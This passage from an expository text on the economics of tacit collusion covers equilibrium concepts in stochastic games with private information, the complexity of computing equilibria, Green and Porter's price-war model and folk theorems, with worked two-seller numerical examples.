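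The two-seller example has only one state, so a seller following a Markov policy charges High with the same probability every week, whatever has happened. Neither seller's price then affects the other's future prices, and charging Low earns 3 or 4 more than charging High this week. Both sellers always charging Low is therefore the only Markov perfect equilibrium, however patient they are and however well they monitor each other.

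The answer changes if the modeller makes last week's prices part of the state, even with the same demand, profits and monitoring. With perfect monitoring, both sellers can then charge High if both charged High last week, and Low otherwise. One price cut leads to Low for ever, because both sellers charge Low after any week with a Low price. This is the permanent trigger policy again, and it is a Markov perfect equilibrium for δ ≥ 4/9 if the game starts in the state where both sellers charge High. The one-state model excludes collusion by assumption, so its low prices are not evidence that the market is competitive.

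Past prices sometimes belong in the state for economic reasons, for example when customers compare today's price with what they paid last time. They can also be there because of a modelling convention, which looks like a matter of notation but can decide whether the equilibrium concept admits collusion. Liu and Zhang, like Nayyar and colleagues, let observations depend only on the state, so the modeller has to include the latest prices in it. Policies based on the state, or on beliefs about it, can then react to those prices. Tang and colleagues let new information depend directly on the actions, so the same market can keep its single state, and only Low-Low remains an equilibrium.

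### The common-information method

Markov perfect equilibrium assumes that every player sees the state. Nayyar and colleagues extend it to games in which two players have private information, the sets of states, actions and observations are finite, and the last period is known. Their method has four steps.

1. Split each agent's information into a common part, which both agents have, and a private part. The common part may only grow. An agent's new private part may depend only on its old one, its own last action and its new observation.
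2. Form a public belief, which gives the probabilities of the state and of both private parts in light of the common part alone. Both agents can calculate it.
3. Replace each agent with a fictitious player who sees only the common part. This player chooses a prescription, a rule that gives an action for every private part the agent might have, and the agent then looks up its own case.
4. Work backwards from the last period. For each possible public belief, find an equilibrium of a one-period game in which an agent's payoff is this period's reward plus the value, already calculated, of next period's public belief.

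The two fictitious players know the same things, so the third step turns a game with unequal information into one with equal information. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium of either game converts into a Nash equilibrium of the other. They call the equilibria that the method finds "common information based Markov perfect equilibria".

Their worked example has two periods and a state that is either 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees the state, while agent 2 sees it correctly with probability 2/3. Both learn everything about the first period before the second begins. The public belief in period 2 then depends only on the first-period state and on whether the two actions matched, and it gives state 1 a probability of 3/4, 1/2 or 3/5.

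The example uses costs instead of rewards. In the last period, it is an equilibrium for both agents to choose action 1 whatever they see. Agent 2's expected cost is then zero, and agent 1's equals the probability of state 1. Adding these later costs to the immediate ones gives the first-period game, in which each agent chooses the opposite of what it saw. The expected total costs are 47/60 for agent 1 and 1/3 for agent 2. The method solves four one-period games here, one for each public belief that can occur, whereas each agent has 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) non-random policies.

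If agents can randomise, every one-period game has an equilibrium, so the method always finds at least one. The number of one-period games can still grow exponentially with the number of periods, but the number of policies grows doubly exponentially.

### Why secret price cuts break the method

The method works only if the public belief does not depend on the policies the agents have been using, a condition that Nayyar and colleagues call strategy independence. Noisy signals of secret prices violate it, because the same common information can lead to different beliefs under different policies. Suppose both sellers see the same bad signal about seller 2's price. If seller 2's policy is to cut its price one week in ten, the signal raises the probability of a cut from 10 to 40 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. If its policy is never to cut, the probability stays at zero and the signal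 must be due to chance.

A seller who secretly departs from its policy can exploit the fact that its rival keeps updating the public belief as if nobody had deviated. The deviator must then track two beliefs, the true one and the rival's mistaken one. Nayyar and colleagues show that its best reply may depend on both, in which case policies that use a single public belief are no longer enough. This resembles Stigler's problem, in which a seller who has secretly cut its price knows why its rival is losing customers, while the rival attributes the loss to chance.

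The condition is unnecessary when the agents share one reward, because they can agree on all the prescriptions beforehand and none has an incentive to deviate. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes this case as an exact reduction to a POMDP whose only agent is a fictitious coordinator. Sellers with separate profits have no such coordinator.

Nayyar and colleagues list several kinds of game that satisfy strategy independence. In one, the agents share all observations and actions after one period, though the condition can fail if the delay is longer. In another, nobody's actions affect the state, and the agents share only their observations of it. In every case, an agent's past actions either become public within one period or do not affect what anyone observes. A secret price cut does neither, because it stays hidden but makes bad signals more likely.

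Even where the method applies, it may find only some of the equilibria. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) extends it to games with continuous states and actions, linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. If costs are quadratic and some further conditions hold, exactly one equilibrium of this type exists, and solving a sequence of linear equations gives it. But Gupta and colleagues also give an example with other Nash equilibria that the method misses. A modeller who computes a unique price path this way has therefore not shown that the market has only one. In zero-sum games, missing some equilibria does not affect predicted payoffs, because every Nash equilibrium gives a particular agent the same payoff. But two sellers are not playing a zero-sum game, because both gain when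 both prices are high.

### When prices reveal private information

Ouyang and colleagues drop strategy independence. In their model, each agent has a private state, such as a seller's production cost, and everyone sees all the actions. If a seller's price depends on its cost, the price reveals something about the cost, which is known as signalling. Suppose a rival initially believes a seller is equally likely to have low or high costs. If a low-cost seller always charges Low and a high-cost seller does so a quarter of the time, seeing Low raises the rival's probability that the seller has low costs to 80 per cent. If both types always charge Low, that probability stays at 50 per cent.

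Because beliefs and optimal policies now depend on each other, Ouyang and colleagues define their equilibrium, the common information based perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as a pair consisting of a set of policies and a rule for updating public beliefs. Each agent's policy uses only its current private state, the public state if there is one, and the public beliefs. The policies must be sequentially rational, and the update rule must agree with Bayes' rule wherever Bayes' rule applies. After an event of probability zero, the update rule may assign any belief that gives no weight to private states ruled out by the game's dynamics.

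Backward induction is still possible, but the prescriptions and the updating rule must be consistent with each other at every step, and sometimes no such pair exists. Ouyang and colleagues proved that this kind of belief-based equilibrium exists for a subclass of games. Tang and colleagues report that the 2016 conjecture by Ouyang and co-authors that one exists in general is false, and they give a short game that has none.

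In that game, Alice sees a number X that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. She then chooses +1 or −1, and the product of her choice and X becomes the new state. Bob sees her choice but neither X nor the new state, and picks Up or Down. Alice earns a bonus c, less than 1/3, for choosing +1. She also earns 2 if the new state is +1 and Bob picks Up, and 1 if it is −1 and he picks Down. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

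In the only Nash equilibrium, Alice makes the new state +1 a third of the time, whichever X she has seen. Bob therefore believes that the state is +1 with probability 1/3 after either of her choices, and he is indifferent between Up and Down. He must still respond differently to the two choices, because choosing +1 brings Alice a bonus that he has to offset to keep her willing to mix. With c = 0.1, he picks Up 43 per cent of the time after −1 and 23 per cent after +1. A policy that depends only on his belief can't do this, because his belief is the same in both cases.

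A trigger policy has the same feature, because the rival changes its behaviour after a price cut even though the cut has not affected demand or costs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that agents can coordinate on information irrelevant to payoffs and that this creates extra equilibria, such as those with punishments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their own concept leaves out such coordination. All actions are also public in their model, so it suits sellers with posted prices and private costs better than sellers who give secret discounts.

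### What an agent can safely forget

Tang and colleagues study how much of the past agents can drop without losing equilibria, using two properties that a summary of the past may have. Summaries are mutually sufficient if each agent loses nothing by relying on its own summary when all the others rely on theirs. An agent's summary is unilaterally sufficient if the agent loses nothing by relying on it, whatever policies the others use.

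To state the stronger property exactly, let kᵢ be agent i's summary, hᵢ its full private history, h₋ᵢ the other agents' histories, h all of these histories together and s the state. The summary is unilaterally sufficient if

P(s, h | kᵢ) = F(hᵢ | kᵢ) × Φ(s, h₋ᵢ | kᵢ),

where F may depend on agent i's policy but not on the others', and Φ on the others' policies but not on agent i's. Once the agent knows its summary, the rest of its history tells it nothing more about the state or the others. If its policy used those details, it could replace them with private coin tosses.

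With mutually sufficient summaries, at least one Nash equilibrium and one sequential equilibrium exist in which players' policies use only the summaries. Unilaterally sufficient summaries preserve the payoffs of every Nash equilibrium and every sequential equilibrium. They can lose some weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium payoffs, as in the earlier game where Alice used her irrelevant label to support a threat.

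Tang and colleagues illustrate the gap between these guarantees with a two-step game. Alice can take 1 for herself, which lowers Bob's payoff by 1, or take nothing. Bob sees what she did and then adds 1 to her payoff or subtracts 1, without affecting his own. If Bob's summary of past play is empty, he has to treat her the same way whatever she did, so she takes the 1. With full memory there is another equilibrium, in which Bob rewards her for taking nothing and punishes her otherwise, so she takes nothing. The empty summary preserves the first equilibrium but rules out the second, which depends on Bob's ability to retaliate.

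The same happens in repeated games with observable actions. Any summary of past prices that the sellers share is mutually sufficient, even an empty one. In the two-seller example, an empty summary leaves Low-Low as the only equilibrium. A modeller can therefore prove that the simplified game has an equilibrium even though the simplification has removed every collusive one. Tang and colleagues study a model like that of Ouyang and colleagues and find that an agent can forget its old private states but keeps its current one and the whole public record. A seller, for example, would forget last year's costs but remember last year's prices.

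The theorems of Nayyar, Ouyang, Tang and their co-authors all assume a known last period. In the two-seller example, that assumption alone rules out High, whatever the sellers remember. Tang and colleagues leave open the extension to games without a last period.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Coarse correlated equilibrium restricts the possible deviations instead of the agents' memories. A device again draws recommendations from a known distribution q, but each agent must decide whether to follow it before hearing its recommendation. An agent who refuses must commit to one fixed action. In a one-period game the condition is

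Σ q(a) [Rᵢ(a) − Rᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

for every agent i and every fixed action a′ᵢ, where the sum runs over all joint actions. Every correlated equilibrium satisfies it, but so do some distributions that agents would disobey once they heard their recommendations.

The weaker condition makes no difference with two prices, because Low is dominant, but it does make a difference with three. Suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge 10, 6 or 4, and two customers buy one unit each. Both customers buy from the cheaper seller, or each seller serves one customer if the prices are equal. The table shows one seller's profit.

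| Own price | Rival charges 10 | Rival charges 6 | Rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **6** | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| **4** | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Both sellers charging 4 is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium. Suppose a device tells both sellers to charge the same price, which is 10 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. A seller that follows the device earns 7.6 on average. Always charging 6 would earn 7.2, because the seller sells nothing when the rival charges 4, and always charging 4 would earn 6.4. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, with nearly twice the competitive profit. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a seller told to charge 10 would charge 6 instead and earn 12.

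These prices are supracompetitive even though the sellers meet only once and cannot retaliate. Finding a market in a coarse correlated equilibrium with high prices would therefore not establish tacit collusion. This matters for agents that learn from experience because Garrido-Merchán notes that a standard family of learning rules reaches coarse correlated equilibria, although it is often said to reach correlated equilibria.

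### How hard equilibria are to compute

In a one-period game with a payoff table, finding a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is easy because the conditions are linear inequalities. It gets much harder when play lasts多 periods. The results below are for the worst case, meaning the hardest games of each kind as size increases.

| Problem | Assumptions | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
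| Decide whether some policy earns at least a given return | One agent with noisy observations; known last period | PSPACE-complete |
| Decide whether some set of policies earns at least a given return | Two or more agents with one shared reward and separate observations; known last period | NEXP-hard |
| Decide whether some policy earns more than a given return | One agent with noisy observations; no last period | Undecidable |
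| Find an approximate stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium | Two agents with separate rewards who both see the state; discounting, no last period | PPAD-hard |
| Find an approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | Known last period; shared information; informative observations | Quasi-polynomial time |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. NEXP is larger and includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Liu and Zhang trace the NEXP result to a 2002 paper by Daniel Bernstein and co-authors on decentralized POMDPs. The result holds with only two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, and no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time.

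This result concerns the best outcome for a team whose members share a reward. In a market, the team would be a cartel that maximises total profit although its members cannot pool their observations. The team's best policies are also a Nash equilibrium, so finding the best equilibrium of a general POSG is at least as hard as finding those policies. The result does not show that finding some equilibrium, not necessarily the best one, is NEXP-hard.

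Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP without a last period, whether some policy's expected return exceeds a given number. A POMDP is a POSG with one agent, so this undecidability carries over to POSGs. Discounting makes the problem less serious in practice, because the distant future then has little effect on returns and an approximate answer needs only a finite number of periods.

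Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang (2022) proved that it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium, in which policies depend only on the current state and are the same in every period. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody has found a generally fast method. The problem is hard even if there are only two agents who take turns, and even if the discount factor and the permitted error stay fixed as the game grows. The result does not depend on partial observation. The difficulty comes from requiring the same policies in every period, since a Markov coarse correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time if the policies may also depend on the date.

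Liu and Zhang obtain a more favourable result for games with partial observation by adding assumptions. The agents must share some of their information, for instance after a short delay, and in the equilibrium results the public belief must again be independent of policies. The observations must also be informative, in the sense that when two distributions over states differ, the observation distributions they produce must differ by at least γ times as much. A signal that is bad with probability 0.1 when the rival charges High and 0.6 when it charges Low has γ = 0.5 as a signal of that price. If the two probabilities were equal, γ would be zero.

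Under these assumptions, common information soon adds little to what players can infer about the state from more recent information. The algorithm can therefore keep only the recent common information and solve the shortened game backwards. For sellers, whose interests neither coincide nor directly conflict, it finds approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, in which no seller can gain more than a small amount from a deviation of the relevant kind. Liu and Zhang also prove hardness results to justify assuming both information sharing and informative observations.

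Quasi-polynomial time is much shorter than exponential time but can still be impractical. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. If sellers share no information, for example because each sees only its own sales, the game is a general POSG and the guarantee does not apply.

### What hardness implies about collusion

These results do not show that collusion is too difficult for software, because a class of games that is hard in the worst case can still contain many easy ones. The two-seller example with perfect monitoring can be solved in a few lines of algebra, and its collusive policy has only two modes. To collude, sellers also don't need to find the cartel's best outcome or a method that works in every market. Two pricing programs could arrive at a trigger policy without computing an equilibrium, either by trial and error or because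 their designers copied it from a textbook.

Checking a proposed policy is often easier than finding one, and Iwasaki and colleagues' program can often check policies with a few modes. This helps an economist or regulator who already suspects a particular scheme. It doesn't help much with listing every equilibrium of a realistic market, and the hardness results are good reason not to expect a general method for doing so.

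Hardness results weaken the common argument that agents will play an equilibrium because they are good at optimising. In a complicated market, even capable agents may be unable to compute one, so a prediction of equilibrium play needs other support, such as evidence of how the agents adjust their prices. Easy computation wouldn't make collusion likely either, because an algorithm that only has to find some equilibrium of the two-seller game can correctly return the one in which both sellers always choose Low.

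## Collusion when all sellers see the same noisy signal

In the example, permanent trigger policies failed when the two sellers saw separate signals, because neither could tell whether the other had had a bad week. If both see the same signal, such as a published weekly index of revenue in their trade, each always knows whether the other is about to retaliate, even though neither can see the other's price.

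### Perfect public equilibrium

A policy is public if it depends only on past public signals, not on the seller's own past prices. Policies form a perfect public equilibrium if they are all public and if, after every possible sequence of public signals, they form a Nash equilibrium from then on. Levin (2006) explains in *Repeated Games II* that this condition restricts policies even where subgame perfection may not, because everyone knows the sequence of public signals. A seller also doesn't need beliefs about its rival's private history, because the rival's policy doesn't use it.

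The restriction to public policies matters little if sellers do not randomise. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, shows that a seller whose rivals use public policies always has a public policy among its best replies, and that every sequential equilibrium in non-random policies has the same outcomes as some perfect public equilibrium. This equivalence can fail when sellers randomise. If both sellers mix between High and Low, each can infer something about its rival's past price from its own past price and the public signal, and both may gain by using that information.

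### Why sellers fight price wars when nobody has cheated

The best-known model of this kind is in Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Several firms sell an identical product, and each secretly decides how much to produce. The market price, which everyone sees, depends on total output and on a random demand shock that nobody sees. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a set level, the trigger price. They then produce the larger quantities of the one-period equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, which lowers the price, before restricting output again.

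In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm knows that the others have no reason to overproduce, so it attributes a low price to weak demand. The firms still respond with a price war, because if they let a low price pass, a firm could overproduce without consequences and restricting output would no longer be in anyone's interest. Under perfect monitoring, only a real deviation triggers punishment, so the threat can work without ever being carried out. Here the firms have to respond to the signal itself, which is sometimes bad by chance. Once a price war has begun, it is rational for each firm to take part because the larger quantities are best replies to each other.

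Green and Porter set out four conditions that an industry should meet for the model to apply:

- it is stable over time, so that firms can form accurate expectations;
- firms choose only their output, so they cannot divide up the market or single out one suspect for punishment;
- apart from each firm's own production, all information is public;
- the signal reflects the firms' conduct imperfectly.

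They add in a footnote that such a scheme could logically arise without an agreement, but that its complexity makes it natural to assume an explicit one. The model is therefore better evidence that sellers can enforce high prices without a court than that they will reach them without talking. Experiments with Q-learning programs under noisy demand try to fill this gap.

### The example with a public signal

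Suppose the public signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both sellers charge High and 0.6 if one of them charges Low. After a bad signal, both charge Low for some number of periods, whatever signals arrive in the meantime. Profits are as before: 10 each when both charge High, 5 each when both charge Low, and 14 for a seller who undercuts.

Let V be a seller's total discounted profit when both are about to charge High, and let L be the amount by which the start of a price war lowers that total. A seller who cuts its price gains 4 today and raises the probability of a war next period by 0.5. It keeps to High if

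0.5 × δL ≥ 4,

which means that δL must be at least 8. At δ = 0.9, a war must cost each seller at least 8.89.

Honest sellers pay for this threat too, because one High period in ten ends with a bad signal. Their total is V = 10 + δ(V − 0.1L). Multiplying V by 1 − δ turns it into an average profit per period:

(1 − δ)V = 10 − 0.1 × δL.

Since δL is at least 8, the average cannot exceed 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. In full, the bound is 10 − 4 × 0.1/0.5, where 4 is the gain from cutting, 0.1 is the probability of a false alarm, and 0.5 is the rise in the probability of a bad signal when a seller cuts.

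For a war of T periods the average profit is

5 + 5(1 − δ) / [1 − δ + 0.1(δ − δᵀ⁺¹)],

which is Green and Porter's formula for the value of collusion, applied to this example. The table gives the results at δ = 0.9.

| Response to a bad signal | Expected loss to each seller (at least 8.89 needed) | Average profit per period | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low for one period | 4.59 | 9.59 | No |
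| Low for two periods | 8.11 | 9.27 | No |
| Low for three periods | 10.89 | 9.02 | Yes |
| Low for ever | 26.32 | 7.63 | Yes |
| Low for ever with probability 0.212, otherwise no change | 8.89 | 9.20 | Yes |

Price wars of one or two periods would leave the sellers better off if both could be relied on to charge High, but they are too short to deter price cuts. A three-period war deters cuts but is somewhat longer than necessary, which is why the average falls short of 9.2. In the long run, the sellers charge the low price in about three of every thirteen periods.

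Permanent punishment is far harsher than it needs to be. As T grows without limit, L approaches 5/(1 − 0.9δ), and the incentive condition becomes 2.5δ ≥ 4 − 3.6δ. This holds when δ is at least 4/6.1, or about 0.656, compared with 4/9 under perfect monitoring. At that discount factor, the policy yields 9.2 per period. More patient sellers earn less from it because they care more about the distant future, which is almost certainly Low. The average drops to 7.63 at δ = 0.9 and 5.46 at δ = 0.99.

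In the last row of the table, the sellers avoid the waste by using a shared random draw. After each bad signal, both look at a public random number, such as the last digits of a lottery result, and switch to Low for good with probability 0.212. The high price then lasts about 47 periods on average instead of ten. A three-period war that follows a bad signal with probability 0.78 also yields 9.2, so the switch need not be permanent. The draw has to be public because otherwise one seller would start a war while the other kept charging High.

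Wolitzky derives the same kind of bound for a partnership game and proves that players cannot earn more than it in any equilibrium in which they always act alike. Greater patience does not raise the bound. A more severe punishment would not raise it either, because sellers could use it less often but would need the same expected loss to deter price cuts. Only a better signal would raise the bound. If the probability of a false alarm fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and the signal were still bad with probability 0.6 after a cut, the bound would rise to 9.64.

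In all these schemes, when a price war is about to start, both sellers know that nobody has cheated, so both would gain by agreeing to ignore the bad signal. With a three-period war, each would gain 10.89. But if they expected to do this every time, each would profit from cutting its price. Sellers who can talk to each other might therefore find the scheme harder to sustain. The definition of equilibrium doesn't capture this difficulty because it covers only changes by one seller at a time.

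### Working with payoffs instead of policies

The example compares a handful of policies. To find everything that sellers could achieve, Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, search over payoffs instead. The idea resembles dynamic programming, in which the value of a decision is today's reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. For each seller, the average payoff vᵢ of a perfect public equilibrium splits into two parts,

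vᵢ = (1 − δ)Rᵢ(a) + δ Σ P(y | a) wᵢ(y),

where a is today's pair of prices, y the public signal and wᵢ(y) the average payoff promised from tomorrow on after signal y. The promises must make today's prices optimal for each seller. They must also be payoffs of perfect public equilibria themselves, since no court will enforce them.

Self-generation resolves the apparent circularity of that last requirement. A set W of payoffs is self-generating if every payoff in W can be produced in this way with promises that also lie in W. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff, because repeatedly replacing each promise with a pair of prices and further promises, without end, specifies a complete policy.

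In the example at δ = 0.9, consider the set containing the payoffs 5 and 9.2 and all lotteries between them. If both sellers charge Low and the continuation payoff is 5 after either signal, each gets 5. If both charge High and the continuation payoff is 9.2 after a good signal and 8.31 after a bad one, each gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 9.2 + 0.1 × 8.31) = 9.2. A seller who cuts its price gets 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 9.2 + 0.6 × 8.31), which is also 9.2, so cutting brings no gain. The payoff of 8.31 again comes from the shared random draw, which gives 5 with probability 0.212 and 9.2 otherwise.

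The method also works without a guess at the answer. It starts with a range of payoffs that is certainly too wide, keeps only the payoffs that can be produced with promises from that range, and repeats with what is left. In the example, if the sellers always charge the same price, the range starts at 5 to 10. The highest payoff that can be produced with promises up to v is 0.92 + 0.9v, so the upper end falls from 10 to 9.92, then to 9.85, and converges to 9.2.

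Pearce and colleagues prove that the best equilibria can have a "bang-bang" property, meaning that the payoffs promised to sellers after each signal need only come from the extremes of the payoff set. When sellers always act alike, the only extremes are the best equilibrium and the worst. According to Levin, the same three economists had applied this approach to Green and Porter's market in 1986. In that market, the worst equilibrium can be harsher than the one-period outcome, and it can end when the signals indicate that everyone has taken part in the punishment, rather than after a fixed time.

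### The folk theorem and the need to know who cheated

Letting the sellers act differently does not lift their average above 9.2. The signal is bad with probability 0.6 whichever seller has cut its price, so it cannot be used to tell which one did. If seller 1 had to hand future profits to seller 2 after a bad signal, seller 1 would have less reason to cut, but seller 2 would have more, since cutting would make the payment more likely. To deter both, a bad signal must lead to lower future profits for both sellers, and the profits they lose go to customers.

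Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, found conditions under which this loss becomes negligible. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can achieve almost any average payoffs that are feasible and leave each player with more than the others could force on it. With public signals, Levin explains, the theorem needs enough variety in the possible payoffs and two statistical conditions:

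- for each seller, different prices must lead to signal distributions that are linearly independent, so that its own deviations are detectable;
- for each pair of sellers, there must be some combination of prices at which a deviation by one can be told apart from a deviation by the other.

Two sellers with two prices each need at least three possible signals for the second condition, as Wolitzky shows. The example has only two.

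Now suppose there is a separate public signal about each seller, bad with probability 0.1 if that seller charges High and 0.6 if it charges Low. The following scheme is based on Wolitzky's partnership game and uses the example's numbers. A seller whose signal is bad pays 8 to the other, and any refusal to pay leads to Low for ever. Cutting its price gains a seller 4 but raises its expected payment by 0.5 × 8 = 4, so it has no incentive to cut. Each seller pays and receives 0.8 per period on average, so both earn 10. Bad signals are as frequent as before but no longer lead to price wars. A seller is willing to pay if 8 is no more than the discounted value of the profits it would lose by refusing, which holds when δ is at least 8/13, or about 0.62.

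Payments between rivals would look very much like an explicit cartel. In the folk theorem, sellers instead shift future business by having the seller with the bad signal charge High for a while as its rival charges Low. In the example this wastes 4 per period, because the pair earns 16 instead of 20. Very patient sellers need only small shifts in average payoffs, and the waste shrinks faster than the shifts do, but it never reaches zero. Levin argues that an average of exactly 10 would require 10 each after every signal, and a seller whose future does not depend on the signal would cut its price today.

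A later *Erratum* replaced the proof of one lemma after Songzi Du found a mistake in it, but the lemma still holds as first stated. The theorem is a limited guide to markets because it applies to competitive prices as much as to high ones. It also concerns the limit as δ approaches 1, so an observer cannot use it to determine what sellers with a particular δ can achieve.

### Why faster reactions may not help

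Repricing more often raises δ from one period to the next, which seems to favour collusion, but it also means sellers learn less in each period. Wolitzky reports a result by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2007) on two firms that adjust output at short intervals and see an average price with normally distributed noise. As the intervals shrink, collusion becomes impossible in any perfect public equilibrium, because the loss of information in each period outweighs the gain in patience. David Rahman (2014) showed that the firms can still collude if their policies need not be public.

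Whether reacting faster helps sellers collude depends on how the information arrives. Suppose the bad signal is an event, such as a leaked invoice, that can happen at any moment, with a probability of 0.1 or 0.6 over a week as before. Sellers who could react at once would earn up to 9.48 per week, compared with 9.2 for sellers who react weekly. Now suppose the event instead indicates good behaviour, such as a large order that arrives less often when somebody is cutting prices. In Wolitzky's version of this case, players who always act alike cannot cooperate at all once the periods are short enough. Nearly every period passes without an event whether or not anyone has cheated, so they cannot sensibly punish the absence of one.

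### Public prices and private costs

In the models so far, sellers hide their actions, but many real sellers post their prices openly and hide their costs instead. Together they would earn the most if the seller with the lowest cost made the sale, but this gives every seller a reason to pretend that its cost is low.

Suppose two sellers compete each week for one customer who will pay up to 10. Each seller's cost is 2 or 6 with equal probability, drawn afresh each week. A truthful seller charges 10 when its cost is high and a cent less when its cost is low, and sellers with equal prices each win the sale half the time. If both are truthful, each earns 3.5 a week on average, compared with 3 if both always charge 10. But a high-cost seller that charges the lower price raises its chance of making the sale from 1/4 to 3/4, which adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to its expected profit that week. It will therefore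 be truthful only if that raises its future profit by at least 2.

One way to deter a high-cost seller from pretending to have low costs is to start a price war after any week in which both sellers charge the lower price. A loss of 4 for each seller is just enough, because a high-cost seller who pretends will meet a low-cost rival half the time. Both sellers have low costs in a quarter of weeks, so the wars reduce each seller's profit by an average of 1 a week. That leaves each with 2.5 a week, less than the 3 they would earn by ignoring their costs and always charging 10.

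Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico find that, in a wide range of settings, sellers who must treat each other symmetrically do best with one rigid price and no price wars. They therefore give up the savings from letting the lower-cost seller produce. Less patient sellers may not be able to sustain the rigid price, because a low-cost seller gains most by undercutting it. The best scheme may then let low-cost sellers charge less, to reduce that temptation.

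Alternatively, the sellers can compensate the high-cost seller with future business, as in Athey and Bagwell's *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (2001). A seller who gives up the sale this week can expect a larger share later. If the sellers adjust their shares only in weeks when their costs are equal, the adjustment doesn't reduce their joint profit, which is then the same whoever serves the customer. When costs can take only a limited number of values, sellers whose discount factor is above some threshold below 1 can earn as much in total as if they knew each other's costs, but they can't keep their market shares equal at all times. The result is better than the 9.2 in the earlier example because the prices show who took the sale, and therefore who is due a larger share later.

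In *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks*, Athey and Bagwell (2008) let each seller's cost persist from one period to the next. Costs therefore form a hidden, changing state, as in the general POSG. A seller's price reveals something about its cost in the next period as well as the current one, which creates the signalling problem that Ouyang and colleagues studied.

### Price wars in the data

Green and Porter argued in 1984 that recurrent price wars may be what keeps collusion going. Until then, economists had usually taken a sudden fall in prices followed by a recovery as a sign that a cartel had broken down, or that established firms were fighting off a new one. Some had concluded that regulators had little to do in such markets, since collusion was failing without their help. A perfectly steady price can be collusive too, as in the models with private costs.

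The main test case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried freight in the 1880s. Robert Porter used weekly data that Thomas Ulen had collected to estimate when the railways were cooperating and when they were in a price war. Green and Porter work through figures close to his estimates. A war has a 2.5 per cent chance of starting in any cooperative week and lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. They call this presumptive evidence that the industry may have behaved as in their model. Because the railways had an open agreement, the evidence is about how a cartel polices an agreement rather than about tacit collusion.

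Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner (1986) explained price wars without noise. In their model, sellers see both demand and each other's past prices, and the temptation to undercut is strongest when demand is high. Suppose that one week in ten is a boom in which all the example's profits triple, and that monitoring is perfect with δ = 0.6. Undercutting in a boom gains a seller 12, while the future profits at stake are worth only 9 even if the sellers could always charge High, so they cannot sustain High in booms. In ordinary weeks, undercutting gains 4 and collusion in future ordinary weeks is worth 6.75, so the sellers can still charge High. With more than two possible prices, they could lower the price in a boom just enough to remove the temptation.

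The two theories therefore differ on timing, since Green and Porter's price wars follow unexpectedly weak demand, while Rotemberg and Saloner's low prices coincide with strong demand. Glenn Ellison (1994) compared the theories on the railway data and found more support for Green and Porter. He also found some signs that railways had secretly cut prices, which never happens in Green and Porter's equilibrium and is closer to Stigler's account.

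Prices can also rise and fall repeatedly without any demand shock. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, studies sellers who take turns setting prices and react only to the rival's current price. One kind of equilibrium is the Edgeworth cycle, in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them raises its price again. If the sellers are patient, their total profit over a symmetric cycle averages at least half the monopoly level. The same model has an equilibrium at the monopoly price, in which an increase in demand may set off a price war, much as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. The shape of the price series helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations, because prices fall gradually in an Edgeworth cycle, whereas in a price war of Green and Porter's kind they drop sharply and then stay low for a time.

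## Collusion when each seller sees a different signal

In Stigler's model, each seller sees only its own sales, so sellers cannot start a price war together as they could with a public signal. Permanent trigger policies fail in this setting, and economists took decades to work out what could replace them.

### Why a bad signal goes unpunished

Suppose again that both sellers follow the permanent trigger policy, with independent private signals and δ = 0.9. If seller 1 sees a bad signal in the first week, it knows that the signal was a false alarm and believes with probability 0.9 that seller 2 will charge High again in the second week.

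A seller's weekly profit minus the competitive profit of 5 is 5 when both charge High, 9 when it undercuts its rival, −3 when its rival undercuts it, and 0 when both charge Low.

If seller 1 punishes, it charges Low from now on. This earns nothing extra against a rival already at Low. Against a rival still at High it earns 9 this week, and the rival stays at High only if it gets a good signal, which now has probability 0.4. The discounted total W is therefore

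W = 9 + 0.9 × 0.4 × W,

which gives W = 14.06. Punishing is worth 0.9 × 14.06 = 12.66.

If seller 1 carries on, it charges High until its next bad signal. Against a rival already at Low, it loses 3 a week until that signal comes. The total is X = −3 + 0.9 × 0.4 × X, or −4.69. Against a rival still at High, the total is

V = 5 + 0.9 × (0.81V + 0.09W + 0.09X).

The terms in the bracket stand for two good signals, a bad signal for seller 1 alone, and a bad signal for seller 2 alone. After two bad signals, both sellers charge Low and earn nothing extra. Solving gives V = 21.25, so the value of continuing is 0.9 × 21.25 − 0.1 × 4.69 = 18.66.

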